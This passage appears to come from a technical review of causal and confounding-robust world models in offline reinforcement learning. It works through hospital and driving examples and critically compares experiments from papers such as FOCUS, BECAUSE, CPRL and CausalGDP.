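The lemma of Schulte and Poupart mentioned earlier implies that the adjustment variable needs to include only what the doctors acted on, not everything that affects recovery. But the log must contain every combination of that information and the treatment decision. If the doctors treated every patient who looked ill, the log would have no record of how such patients do without treatment.

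### An interval of possible values

When nobody recorded u, a learner can still assume a limit on how much u influenced the doctors. Kausik and colleagues assume that, for any type of patient, the odds of treatment are within a factor of Γ of the overall odds for patients with the same recorded state. In the first hospital, the overall odds are 1 and the odds for ill-looking patients are 9, so Γ is 9.

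Let p be the recorded probability of an action in a given state. Each true transition probability for that action then lies between α and β times the recorded one, where

α = p + (1 − p)/Γ and β = Γ − (Γ − 1)p.

At Γ = 9 and p = 0.5, α is 0.56 and β is 5. The chance of recovery with treatment is therefore at least 0.56 × 45, or 25 per cent. The chance of not recovering is at least 0.56 × 55, or 31 per cent, so the chance of recovery is at most 69 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

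| Γ | Treatment rates it allows | Recovery if all treated | Recovery if none treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 2 | 33–67% | 34–59% | 63–81% |
| 3 | 25–75% | 30–63% | 50–83% |
| 9 | 10–90% | 25–69% | 42–86% |

From Γ = 2.2 upward, the intervals overlap and no longer show whether the treatment helps. Someone who assumed Γ was 2 would confidently and wrongly conclude that the treatment does harm. Γ can't be determined from the record, so any limit on it has to come from knowledge of how the doctors work.

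For decisions over several steps, Kausik and colleagues search all the transition models within these limits for the one that gives the new policy its lowest value. They assume that the hidden variable's value at each step is unrelated to its earlier values, and that it affects transitions but not rewards. They also assume that the new policy ignores the hidden variable and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time.

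With Γ = 1 + ε and unlimited data, the resulting lower bound is below the true value by at most order εH². The paper's two-environment example shows that an error of order εH is unavoidable, so there may be room for improvement when the horizon H is long. With a finite log, more data brings the estimate closer to the lower bound, not to the true value.

An earlier method, confounded fitted Q-evaluation, computes the worst case separately at each step. The model-based method uses one transition model throughout, which rules out some inconsistent worst cases, so with unlimited data its bound is never looser. In a 16-square grid world with eight steps, its bound was at least as tight from every starting square. Subtracting a worst-case allowance from an ordinary estimate would be simpler, but in the grid world that allowance is at least 32ε, or 3.2 even at Γ = 1.1, which is too large to be useful.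 *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the worst-case idea to deep Q-learning, for problems too large for tables.

### Hidden variables that persist

Many hidden variables persist from step to step, as a patient's genetic condition does throughout treatment. Earlier states and actions then carry information about the patient that the current state lacks, so a one-step model can fail even if the doctors know nothing about the condition. Kausik and colleagues give an example in which Γ is 1 and the new policy's true value grows in proportion to H, but the estimate from ordinary fitted Q-evaluation grows no faster than the logarithm of H, even with unlimited data.

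It can also help if the hidden variable never changes for a given patient, because an algorithm can then sort long patient histories into groups that respond differently. The algorithm evaluates the new policy in each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. Kausik and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the policy's true value if the groups' transitions differ clearly in some situation that appears often in the log, the histories are long enough, and each group's data cover the new policy. In a sepsis simulator with the patients' diabetes status hidden, the approach did much better than methods that ignored confounding. It would not work in the hospital above, where each patient's history has only one decision and so gives the algorithm no basis for grouping.

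### Two nurses' notes

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. Suppose two nurses each note whether a patient looks ill, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Neither note is related to the treatment, the recovery or the other note once we account for how the patient really looked.

Treating one nurse's note as if it were the truth removes little of the bias. Adjusting for nurse A's notes alone gives recovery rates of 48 per cent with treatment and 72 per cent without. With both nurses' notes, a learner can do better:

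| Treated patients | Nurse B noted as ill | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A noted as ill | 78% | 41% |
| Nurse A noted as well | 62% | 55% |

Both columns change linearly with the share of patients who really looked ill. Nurse B noted 50 per cent of all patients as ill, and extending the line to 50 per cent gives the correct recovery rate of 65 per cent. The same method gives 55 per cent for untreated patients.

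This extrapolation magnifies random errors. With 1,000 patients, the estimate for treatment has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.5 if the hospital had recorded how patients looked. If nurse A's notes were pure guesses, the two rows would be the same, so there would be no line to extend.

The same calculation can use a bridge function, which replaces the hidden variable with a function of a proxy. For treated patients, the function equals 1.07 if nurse B noted "well" and 0.23 if nurse B noted "ill". (It can exceed 1 because it isn't a probability.) In each row of the table, its average matches the recovery rate, and over all patients it averages 0.65. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses bridge functions to evaluate policies in partially observed processes, where the log contains observations but not the state behind them. *Pessimism in the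 Face of Confounders* (2022) combines bridge functions with pessimism to choose a policy.

### Which parts of the model get corrected?

In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), Hong, Qi and Xu (2024) learn one set of bridge functions for rewards and another for transitions. Their proxies are the current observation, the history, and a measurement taken before the first decision. The history and the early measurement must together contain enough information to distinguish the hidden states, and suitable bridge functions must exist. The log alone can't confirm these conditions because they concern an unrecorded state.

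Under these conditions, the data need to cover only the best policy, and the bound on the loss grows polynomially with the number of steps. The bridge functions describe the environment, so they don't depend on the policy. In comparable model-free methods, the bridge functions do depend on the policy, and the bridge conditions must hold for every policy under consideration. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) keeps the same identification strategy but uses the data more efficiently, by dividing the log into several parts and using each part in turn for each stage of the estimation.

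*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, uses past and current observations as proxies to correct the expected reward. It does not correct the transition model, which still reflects how the data-collecting policy chose actions. In the hospital example, where recovery is the next state, the transition model would still predict recovery rates of 45 per cent with treatment and 75 per cent without.

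The method also requires the hidden variable to persist across steps. If it took a fresh value at each step, as the interval method of Kausik and colleagues assumes, past observations would contain no information about its current value.

The paper's main theorem does not cover its simulation of an intensive care unit, because the theorem requires an inverse of the matrix that links the previous observation to the full hidden state. The simulation has four recorded conditions and two hidden risk profiles, which makes eight full states but only four observations, and an eight-by-four matrix has no inverse. In that simulation, the method's policy earned about 1.4 per cent more than a policy from an uncorrected model.

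### Comparing doctors instead of patients

Variation in how the data were collected can also make up for the missing variable. Suppose the hospital assigns patients to doctors at random. One doctor follows the pattern above and treats half of all patients, and 60 per cent recover. A second doctor treats everyone who looks ill and 60 per cent of those who look well, which is 80 per cent of patients overall, and 63 per cent recover. The second doctor's treatment rate is 30 percentage points higher and the recovery rate is 3 points higher. Dividing 3 by 30 gives the correct effect, which is that treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 points.

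This works only if the record identifies the doctors and the treatment has the same effect on all patients, as it does here. If the effect varied, the comparison would describe only the patients whom the two doctors would treat differently.

A learner that can act in the environment can vary its own actions. *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* fits a model with a hidden variable to both a confounded log and data from the learner's own interactions.

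### Noise in the demonstrations

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* deals with several agents whose hidden intentions influence their actions. For example, a self-driving car's model might learn to accelerate because the neighbouring car moves, when the real reason is that the light has turned green. The method, ICWM, adds noise while the agents produce their demonstrations:

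P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × expert's policy + σ × random policy.

At σ = 0 the agents always follow the expert, and at σ = 1 they act at random. The main theorem gives the effect of one agent's action by averaging over the other agents' actions:

P(s′ | do(aᵢ), history) = Σ P(s′ | aᵢ, other actions, history) × P(other actions | history).

ICWM assumes that the hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, so the formula leaves them out. Under this assumption, the intentions cause no further bias if the log contains all the actions. The remaining problem is coverage, because if the agents always act together, the log has no examples of what happens when only one of them acts. The noise adds these examples.

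For n agents and N samples, the bound on the error in a new policy's value is proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ). With four agents, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the data needed for the same bound by a factor of 625. The proof covers only finite tables.

The experiments used three coordination tasks, one of which had two to four agents. As σ rose, the models' prediction errors under an adversarial policy fell steadily in all three tasks, by up to a factor of 100 in navigation. Adding demonstrations without raising σ made little difference. But very strong noise made the models transfer less well to altered environments.

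The learned graph mattered less than the noise level σ. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better in new situations, but this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same σ. When the agents could see the full state, a model without a graph did just as well. The graph helped when the agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, and models with a corrupted graph did worse than models without one.

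The hospital violates ICWM's assumption, because whatever makes a patient look ill also affects recovery directly. If the doctors made half of their decisions by coin toss and the record didn't mark which ones, recovery would appear to be 55 per cent with treatment and 65 per cent without. The treatment would look harmful until more than three quarters of decisions were random. If the record marked the random decisions, those patients alone would give an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. Either way, someone has to add the randomness while collecting the data, so the method can't correct the bias in an existing log.

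### The reweighting step in BECAUSE

*BECAUSE*, whose error bound appeared in the last section, assumes two kinds of hidden variable. One, u_π, links states to actions through the data-collecting policy. The other, u_c, affects how the environment responds to a state and an action. To remove the effect of u_π, the method reweights the transitions:

T(s′ | s, a) = Eᵤ[ T(s′ | s, a, u) π_D(a | s, u) ] / Eᵤ[ π_D(a | s, u) ],

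where Eᵤ averages over the hidden variables and π_D is the data-collecting policy. For the hospital's treated patients, this gives

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45,

which is the biased figure from the record. Multiplying by π_D gives the most weight to the patients whom the doctors treated most often. By Bayes' rule, that is how the record already weights them (as long as the mix of hidden types doesn't vary with the recorded state). The adjustment formula leaves π_D out.

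If u_π and u_c are unrelated, the formula gives the correct transition. But the unweighted record does too, because the doctors' choices then carry no information about how patients would respond. The reweighting therefore doesn't remove confounding in either case.

The experiments don't clearly test this step. They vary u_π by using data from random, medium and expert policies, which differ in skill rather than in their information about a hidden cause of the outcome. Good task results could therefore come from other parts of the method, such as its sparse model or its pessimism.

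### Does an unchanging graph identify the effect?

*BECAUSE* also assumes that the causal graph stays the same when u_c changes between training and testing. The paper writes this as M(u_c) = M(u_c′), where M is the matrix that links current features to next-step features. If this means that every entry of M stays the same, then u_c does not affect the transition, and the assumption rules out the confounding instead of correcting for it.

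If an unchanging graph means only that the same arrows are present, their strengths can still differ, and the log may not reveal the difference. The two hospitals have identical records and the same graph of recorded variables, in which treatment and vital signs both influence recovery. But treatment raises recovery by 10 points in one hospital and lowers it by 30 in the other, so an unchanging graph isn't enough to identify the effect of treatment. The proof of the error bound in *BECAUSE* doesn't address this problem, since it assumes that the transition frequencies in an infinitely large log equal the true transition probabilities.

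The assumption instead justifies leaving an input out in a new environment if that input had no arrow to the target during training. Assumptions about missing arrows can also help with hidden confounding, but only if they concern the hidden variable. The calculation with the nurses' notes works because the notes don't affect recovery, and ICWM relies on an agent's intention having no direct arrow to the next state.

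## Have causal models beaten plain ones in offline experiments?

Causal models have outscored plain ones in most of the comparisons below, but few of the experiments changed only the model's inputs. Causal methods often also add networks, a different planner or outside knowledge, and any of these could raise the score. The most informative experiments keep these equal and include a correlation that later stops holding. They also report both how well each model predicts and how much reward its policy earns.

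### How FOCUS works

FOCUS learns a graph and passes it to an existing offline method. It runs the kernel-based conditional independence test once for each pair of a current variable and a next-state variable, which gives a table of p-values.

To turn this table into arrows, FOCUS needs a threshold. Zhu and colleagues don't use 0.05 or any other fixed level. They expect the p-values of real arrows to be far below the rest, so they sort all the p-values from low to high and choose the pᵢ that gives the largest value of

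pᵢ₊₁/(i + 1) − pᵢ/i.

Dividing by the rank gives less weight to gaps among the high p-values. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.90. The widest gap is between 0.45 and 0.90, so without the division the threshold would be 0.45 and five arrows would be accepted. The formula instead gives a threshold of 0.004, which accepts three. But a small change in one p-value can change the threshold. If the last p-value were 1.00, the threshold would be 0.45.

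FOCUS then makes one copy of the base neural network for each next-state variable. In each copy, it sets an input to zero if the graph has no arrow from that input to the copy's variable, and it keeps only the prediction for that variable. Together, the copies replace the world model in MOPO, the plain method that penalises uncertain predictions. In principle, the same masking would work with any offline method that learns a world model.

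FOCUS doesn't choose the graph by its prediction error on held-out records, which favoured the spurious input in some of the ridge regression examples.

### Recovering the car's graph

Zhu and colleagues checked the learned graphs in Toy Car Driving, where a simulated car has to reach a destination on a flat surface. The state has six variables (direction, speed, two velocity components and two position coordinates) and the only action is the steering angle, so there are 42 possible arrows. They knew which arrows were real because they had designed the environment.

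| Method | Accuracy | Variance over five runs | Records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 0.993 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| FOCUS with a linear test | 0.62 | 0.173 | 1 million |
| FOCUS, also holding next-step variables fixed | 0.65 | 0.212 | 1 million |
| LNCM | 0.52 | 0.025 | 10 million |

With 42 possible arrows, an accuracy of 0.993 means roughly one mistake in every three or four graphs. Accuracy fell sharply when the test held next-step variables fixed. It also fell sharply with a linear test, which can miss the curved relationship between the car's velocity components.

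LNCM is a weak baseline. It is an online method that scores possible graphs using data from interventions, and Zhu and colleagues adapted it to a fixed dataset. The adapted version gave almost every arrow a probability of about 50 per cent, so its accuracy is close to chance. This shows that the online method doesn't transfer easily to offline data, but it is little evidence of how FOCUS compares with other offline ways of finding a graph. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Zhu and colleagues report that FOCUS also outperforms causal offline methods. The figures here are from the 2022 preprint.

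The accuracy score also treats all mistakes alike, although a missing parent usually does more harm than an extra input.

### Returns against MOPO

The policy experiments used Toy Car Driving and Inverted Pendulum, a standard task in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Each task had three datasets. The first came from random policies, the second ("medium") from one partly trained policy, and the third ("replay") from the whole training of that policy. The table gives each method's return with its spread.

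| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM | FOCUS minus MOPO | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 | 98.4 | 4.1 |
| Car, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 | −8.8 | −0.4 |
| Car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 22.4 | 3.6 |
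| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 |

The last column is a new calculation that assumes the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the number Zhu and colleagues used for the graph test. On that assumption, the gaps are clear for the car with random data and the pendulum with medium data. The gap for the car with replay data is probably real, though the two methods' spreads overlap. The other three gaps are too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

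Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts that a causal model's advantage should shrink as the data become more diverse, because spurious correlations weaken. The pendulum results fit this prediction, as FOCUS gained most on the medium data, which were the least diverse, and least on the replay data, which were the most diverse. A further test, in which the researchers added a growing share of replay data to the medium data, also fits. FOCUS did well with a small share, while MOPO needed a large one.

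The car results fit the theory less well. The medium data follow a single path from the start to the destination, so the theory predicts a large advantage for the causal model, but FOCUS and MOPO both failed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a causal model can fail when the data are extremely biased. They don't report the graph's accuracy for each dataset, so the reason is unclear. The tests may have identified the wrong parents, or the data may have covered too few values of the right ones.

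### Why only one MuJoCo task?

MOPO is best known for its results on tasks in which simulated robots run or hop, but Zhu and colleagues left these out. MuJoCo, the simulator for these tasks, computes each recorded step as many small steps with the same action. Even if each variable depends directly on only a few others in one small step, it can depend on many more over the whole recorded step.

For example, in a row of six joints where each joint directly affects only its neighbours, the first joint affects the third after two small steps and the sixth after five. The causal graph for a log that records only every fifth small step would therefore have an arrow from every joint to every other joint.

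Zhu and colleagues say that no input is spurious in most MuJoCo tasks, so FOCUS becomes ordinary MOPO. Inverted Pendulum is an exception because its graph stays sparse. Their reasoning is sound, but it means that the experiments offer no evidence about the most common offline benchmarks. It also suggests that sparsity depends partly on how often the state is recorded.

### Six networks against one

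FOCUS differs from MOPO in its number of networks as well as its masks. Zhu and colleagues describe FOCUS as using a full copy of the base network for every next-state variable, so its model of the car has six networks, while MOPO's has one. The extra capacity might help, or the separate networks might learn more easily because they don't share internal features.

An experiment that kept the six copies but gave each one all seven inputs would have separated these effects. A score of about −30 on the random car data, like MOPO's, would have meant that the masks explain the gain, while a score of about 68 would have meant that the separate networks do.

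Zhu and colleagues also don't report how they tuned the networks or how accurately the two models predicted the next state. Without those accuracy figures, the experiments don't test the theory's claims that spurious inputs lead to prediction error and that prediction error leads to errors in a policy's value.

### Eighteen tasks for BECAUSE

Lin, Ding and colleagues presented *BECAUSE*, which has a broader set of experiments, at NeurIPS 2024. The method runs independence tests on its learned features to decide which entries of the matrix M to keep, and alternates between updating the features and the matrix. It plans by simulating sequences of actions in the model and subtracting a penalty for transitions that look unlike the data.

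The 18 tasks come from three environments, each with random, medium and expert data. Lin and colleagues tested the methods twice for each of the nine datasets, once in a familiar environment and once in a changed one.

| Environment | Task | State and action variables | Episodes per dataset | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | a robot arm lifts a cube | 33 and 4 | 1,000 | combinations of cube colour and position |
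| Unlock | an agent fetches a key and opens a door in a small grid | 110 and 8 | 200 | position and number of doors |
| Crash | a planner creates dangerous encounters between a car and pedestrians | 22 and 8 | 1,000 | number of pedestrians |

Only the changed Lift environment alters a correlation planted in the training data, the one between the cube's colour and its position. The changes in Unlock and Crash alter the task instead, for example by requiring the agent to open more doors, so a model could fail those tests without having learned any false cause.

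The ten baselines include MOPO, TD3+BC (a model-free offline method) and several causal methods. Three of the causal methods were designed for online learning, and Lin and colleagues used only the rules for training a model from those three. Averaged over the nine datasets, *BECAUSE* succeeded in 73.3 per cent of episodes in familiar environments and 43.0 per cent in changed ones, compared with 53.4 and 28.1 per cent for MOPO.

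This comparison is more even than the one between FOCUS and MOPO. Lin and colleagues list the same hidden-layer widths for *BECAUSE* and MOPO in each environment, and use the same planning settings for both. They don't report total parameter counts or how much they tuned each method. Their version of MOPO measures uncertainty by counting, while the original uses the spread that its networks predict.

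The success rates are probably too high for every method, because Lin and colleagues averaged the best result from each of ten runs. If a method's success rate fluctuates during training, its best result will be well above its typical one. A user with only a log couldn't pick the best moment to stop training, because that requires testing the policy in the environment.

In Lift, perfectly imitating the policies that collected the data would have done as well as *BECAUSE* or better. The medium policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the expert always did, while *BECAUSE* reached 59.5 and 92.8 per cent on their data in the familiar environment. But in Unlock, it turned medium data with a success rate of 46 per cent into a policy that succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

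### The ablation

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. In one ablation, Lin and colleagues gave *BECAUSE* a fully connected matrix, which is the closest test of causal structure in this group of experiments. In another, they kept the sparse matrix but learned it once from all the data, without the repeated updates. The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over the three data qualities.

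| Environment | *BECAUSE* | Fully connected | Matrix learned once | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, familiar | 62.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| Lift, changed | 49.1 | 30.5 | 39.7 | 38.2 |
| Unlock, familiar | 76.0 | 68.6 | 23.3 | 65.0 |
| Unlock, changed | 59.5 | 49.9 | 16.1 | 32.0 |
| Crash, familiar | 81.7 | 66.3 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Crash, changed | 20.2 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| All familiar | 73.3 | 57.9 | 39.3 | 53.4 |
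| All changed | 43.0 | 33.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 |

The sparse version scored 15.4 points higher than the fully connected one in familiar environments and 9.8 points higher in changed ones. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 tasks. The other two tasks were both in Crash, and in one of them the fully connected version scored higher, with 26.9 per cent against 20.7.

In Lift, *BECAUSE* kept 79 per cent of its success rate when the link between colour and position changed, and the fully connected version and MOPO each kept 78 per cent. If the fully connected model had relied on that link, it should have lost a larger share of its successes than *BECAUSE* did. The causal structure improved the success rate by about the same proportion when the link still held, so it may have helped mainly by making the model easier to learn from limited data.

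Another experiment gives more support to the causal explanation. *BECAUSE*'s lead over MOPO grew when Lin and colleagues raised the number of confounders to as much as eight times the original. But the two methods differ in more than their causal structure, and the paper doesn't report results for a fully connected version of *BECAUSE* with the added confounders.

The ablation also changes more than the number of arrows in the graph. The fully connected version uses a simpler linear form in place of the model's two-sided form, which has separate features for the current and next step. It also no longer alternates between learning the graph and learning the features. The features feed into the uncertainty penalty, so the planner's pessimism may change too.

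The version that learned its matrix only once had a sparse graph, but in Unlock it succeeded about a third as often as the fully connected version. A poor graph, or a good graph with features that don't suit it, can therefore be worse than no graph. In Lift, however, the same sparse version did better than the fully connected one.

Pessimism contributed about as much as structure in the changed environments. A version of *BECAUSE* that kept its graph but planned without the pessimism penalty scored 64.4 per cent in familiar environments and 32.4 per cent in changed ones. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 8.9 percentage points in familiar environments and 10.6 in changed ones, while removing the structure lowered it by 15.4 and 9.8.

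### Does a lower model loss mean success?

Lin and colleagues examined prediction error as well as success, which is unusual, but they did so only in Unlock. They collected 5,000 episodes for each method and dataset, and compared the model's loss in successful episodes with its loss in failed ones. A useful model should predict successful episodes better, since otherwise a low loss is little help to the planner in identifying which actions work.

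With expert data, the distance between the distributions of losses in successful and failed episodes was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for *BECAUSE* and 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ for MOPO. With medium data, the distances were 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and MOPO's losses weren't significantly lower in successful episodes. With random data, neither model's loss separated successful episodes from failed ones.

These results suggest that *BECAUSE*'s loss is a better guide to success, but they don't show that its predictions are more accurate. Showing that would require comparing the two models' errors on the same transitions, preferably ones that a new policy produces. The printed hypothesis test also seems to be reversed. Its null hypothesis is that successful episodes have lower loss, so a small p-value would be evidence against what the researchers want to show.

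### Borrowing a graph from physiology

In *Causal prompting model-based offline reinforcement learning*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report a much larger gap on the task of choosing insulin doses for people with diabetes. They took their causal graph, which contains 37 causal relations, from an established simulator of how the body handles glucose and insulin rather than learning it from the log. Researchers had built the simulator from measurements of 204 healthy people after meals. The method, CPRL, uses patient data to fit the parameters that differ between people.

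The main experiment used logs from nine people with type 1 diabetes, who had recorded their meals, doses and glucose levels in a phone app. To test the world model, Yu and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary neural network or a recurrent one, which carries information from earlier steps, and kept the same method for learning the policy. The average reward per step was 14.9 with the causal model, −122.4 with the ordinary network and −120.4 with the recurrent one. The causal model led to the highest reward for all nine patients and reached the lowest prediction loss in the learning curves shown.

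This is a fairer test than comparing CPRL with MOPO, which scored −402.5, because the policy method stays the same. But besides a list of parents, the simulator gives the causal model equations and unrecorded quantities, such as the amount of insulin in the liver, while the plain networks have only the recorded data. The result shows that good physiological knowledge is valuable when patients' records are few and noisy, but not how much of the gain came from leaving out inputs.

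The scoring is also a problem. Yu and colleagues describe each score as the policy's reward on the logged dataset, but the log doesn't show what would have happened if a patient had taken a different dose. They don't explain how they estimated those missing outcomes. If they used the causal model, the test would favour policies trained in that model.

The paper also reports a test on ten simulated patients, in which CPRL averaged 17.6 and MOPO −428.2. CPRL started with the correct structure because its graph came from the same simulator. The paper is inconsistent about whether CPRL learned offline in this experiment. According to the description of the set-up, it collected new data as it learned, but according to the discussion of the results, it used a fixed dataset.

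### A light that follows the door

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) gives a clearer example of a broken correlation, though its experiment is online. An agent earns a reward for opening a door. A light comes on when the door is open but doesn't affect the reward. An agent that mistakes the light for the cause of the reward may do badly when the light breaks.

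In the numerical version, a variable X determines the reward and a second variable Z follows X with a little noise. C-MBPO, the causal method, learns a graph from independence tests and then a separate group of networks for each variable. The plain baseline, MBPO, also learns a world model and trains its policy partly on simulated data. Both agents trained by interacting with the environment for 100 episodes. The highest possible expected reward per episode was 20.

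| Test environment | SAC (no world model) | MBPO (plain) | C-MBPO (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z follows X, as in training | 18.61 | 18.64 | 19.06 |
| Z is always 0 | 17.64 | 16.96 | 19.05 |

The causal agent beat MBPO by only 0.4 in the training environment, but by 2.1 when Z stopped carrying information. When Caron and colleagues reversed the relationship, so that Z was high when X was low, MBPO's reward fell to 1.30 and SAC's to 9.61. The agent with a plain world model therefore did worse than the agent with no model. Caron and colleagues suggest that this is because MBPO learns the false link both in its policy and in its model of the reward.

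The experiment demonstrates the danger well, but under conditions that suit the causal method. It has only two state variables, and the researchers planted the correlation and then reversed it. They don't report prediction errors or how they matched the sizes of the models. A training log with the same correlation could produce the same failure offline, but the learner couldn't collect more varied data before building its graph.

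Two offline successes described earlier, the cube experiments by Armengol Urpí and colleagues and the box experiments in MoCoDA, also came from tests that required arrangements missing from the training data.

### Guiding a diffusion policy

*CausalGDP* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds causal information to a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. It learns masks for the state transitions and rewards from offline data. At each denoising step, the resulting model pushes the action toward a higher predicted reward. The method then interacts with the environment and keeps updating its graph and policy, so only the first stage is offline.

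CausalGDP scores slightly higher on average than Diffusion-QL, a similar method without a causal graph. It averages 190.0 against 185.7 on six maze tasks, and 70.8 against 69.6 on six navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. CausalGDP's spread on each robot task was between 2 and 9 points, so the 1.2-point difference is not convincing.

The baselines were also tested under different conditions. Xiao and colleagues copied the best scores from the baselines' original papers, and some of those baselines learn only from a fixed dataset. For several robot-movement tasks, they also collected new data in a later version of the simulator. Any advantage could therefore come from interaction or different data as well as from the causal masks.

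Their most useful experiment corrupts the graph on purpose.

| Maze | Learned graph | Corrupted graph | Diffusion-QL (no graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 165.4 ± 6.2 | 137.5 ± 5.0 | 159.3 |
| Medium | 175.3 ± 4.3 | 158.3 ± 6.5 | 174.2 |
| Large | 266.2 ± 4.6 | 228.3 ± 8.5 | 252.9 |

The corrupted version scored 10 to 17 per cent lower than the version with the learned graph, so the graph clearly affects the policy. The corrupted version also scored lower than Diffusion-QL in every maze, although Xiao and colleagues call the loss slight and this version still competitive. A second way of learning the graph gave nearly the same scores as the first, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular search procedure.

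A bad graph can do harm even if a good one helps little. To measure how much a good graph helps, Xiao and colleagues would need to run CausalGDP with every arrow present in the graph. They report neither such a run nor a comparison of prediction errors between models with different graphs.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "capacity" means the size and number of the networks. Scores are in each experiment's own units, and the causal method's score is listed first.

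| Comparison | Offline? | Scores | Equal capacity and tuning? | Planted correlation? | Prediction error reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS and MOPO (Zhu and colleagues) | yes | higher in 5 of 6 datasets, clearly in 2 | no, one network per variable against one; tuning not reported | built into the car task only | no |
| *BECAUSE* and its fully connected version | yes | 73.3 and 57.9 familiar; 43.0 and 33.2 changed | unclear, as the form of the model also changes | in Lift only | no |
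| *BECAUSE* and MOPO | yes | 73.3 and 53.4 familiar; 43.0 and 28.1 changed | same layer widths and planning settings; tuning not reported | in Lift only | model loss, in Unlock only |
| CPRL and an ordinary network (Yu and colleagues) | yes, for real patients | 14.9 and −122.4 | no, CPRL also has physiological equations | no | learning curves |
| C-MBPO and MBPO (Caron and colleagues) | no | 19.06 and 18.64 familiar; 19.05 and 16.96 with Z at 0 | not reported; C-MBPO has separate networks for each variable | yes | no |
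| CausalGDP and Diffusion-QL (Xiao and colleagues) | first stage only | 190.0 and 185.7 in mazes | no, baseline scores copied from earlier papers | no | no |

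## When does a plain model do as well as a causal one?

A causal model does better than a plain one by leaving out inputs that would distort its predictions. It should have little advantage if almost every input is a direct cause of what is being predicted, if the inputs vary independently in the logged data, or if the correlations in that data still hold under the new policy. When the inputs are noisy measurements, leaving some out can make predictions worse.

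### Dense graphs

If every input is a parent of every next-state variable, the causal and plain models use the same inputs. Zhu and colleagues gave this reason for leaving most MuJoCo tasks out of their tests of FOCUS.

A causal model also has little advantage when the graph is nearly dense. In a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, the squared error due to limited data is proportional to the number of inputs. If 15 of 18 inputs are parents, the plain model needs only 1.2 times as many records (18/15) as the causal one for the same error. A method that has to learn the graph could easily lose more than this advantage by missing a parent, since more data doesn't remove the resulting error.

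### Correlations that are weak or stay the same

Suppose the brake and the wipers each have variance 1, and only the brake affects speed. Their correlation is r in the log and r′ under the new policy. If both models use ordinary least squares and the log is reasonably long, a new calculation shows that the plain model needs about

2(1 − r r′) / (1 − r²)

times as many records as the brake-only model to reach the same average squared error under the new policy.

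| Correlation in the log | New policy keeps it | New policy has 0.5 | New policy has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 51 | 101 |

If the two controls vary independently in the log, the plain model needs only twice as many records as the causal model, whatever the new policy does. The same is true if the new policy keeps the logged correlation, however strong. The causal model has a large advantage only when the controls are strongly correlated in the log and the new policy weakens that correlation.

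Offline methods that keep the policy close to the logged data, such as TD3-BC, tend to preserve the correlations in that data. This limits the harm from spurious inputs, but it also rules out many of the policies for which a causal model would be most useful.

Experiments with planted correlations show a similar pattern. In the door-and-light experiment by Caron and colleagues, the causal agent did only slightly better until the correlation broke. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods meant to perform well on data from new sources. These methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the planted correlation.

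### Two noisy speedometers

So far, the log has contained each parent's exact value. Suppose instead that a car's next position depends on its true speed, but the log contains only a wheel sensor's reading, m₁, and a GPS reading, m₂. The true speed, measured as a difference from its average, has variance 1, and each device adds independent noise with variance 1. An expert draws a graph in which the wheel reading is the parent and the GPS reading is a redundant copy.

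The best linear estimate of the speed from the wheel reading alone is m₁/2, with an error variance of 1/2. With both readings it is (m₁ + m₂)/3, with an error variance of 1/3. The inverse of the error variance is 1 for the natural spread of speeds plus 1 for each reading. Dropping the GPS reading therefore raises this part of the squared prediction error by 50%, and more records don't remove that increase.

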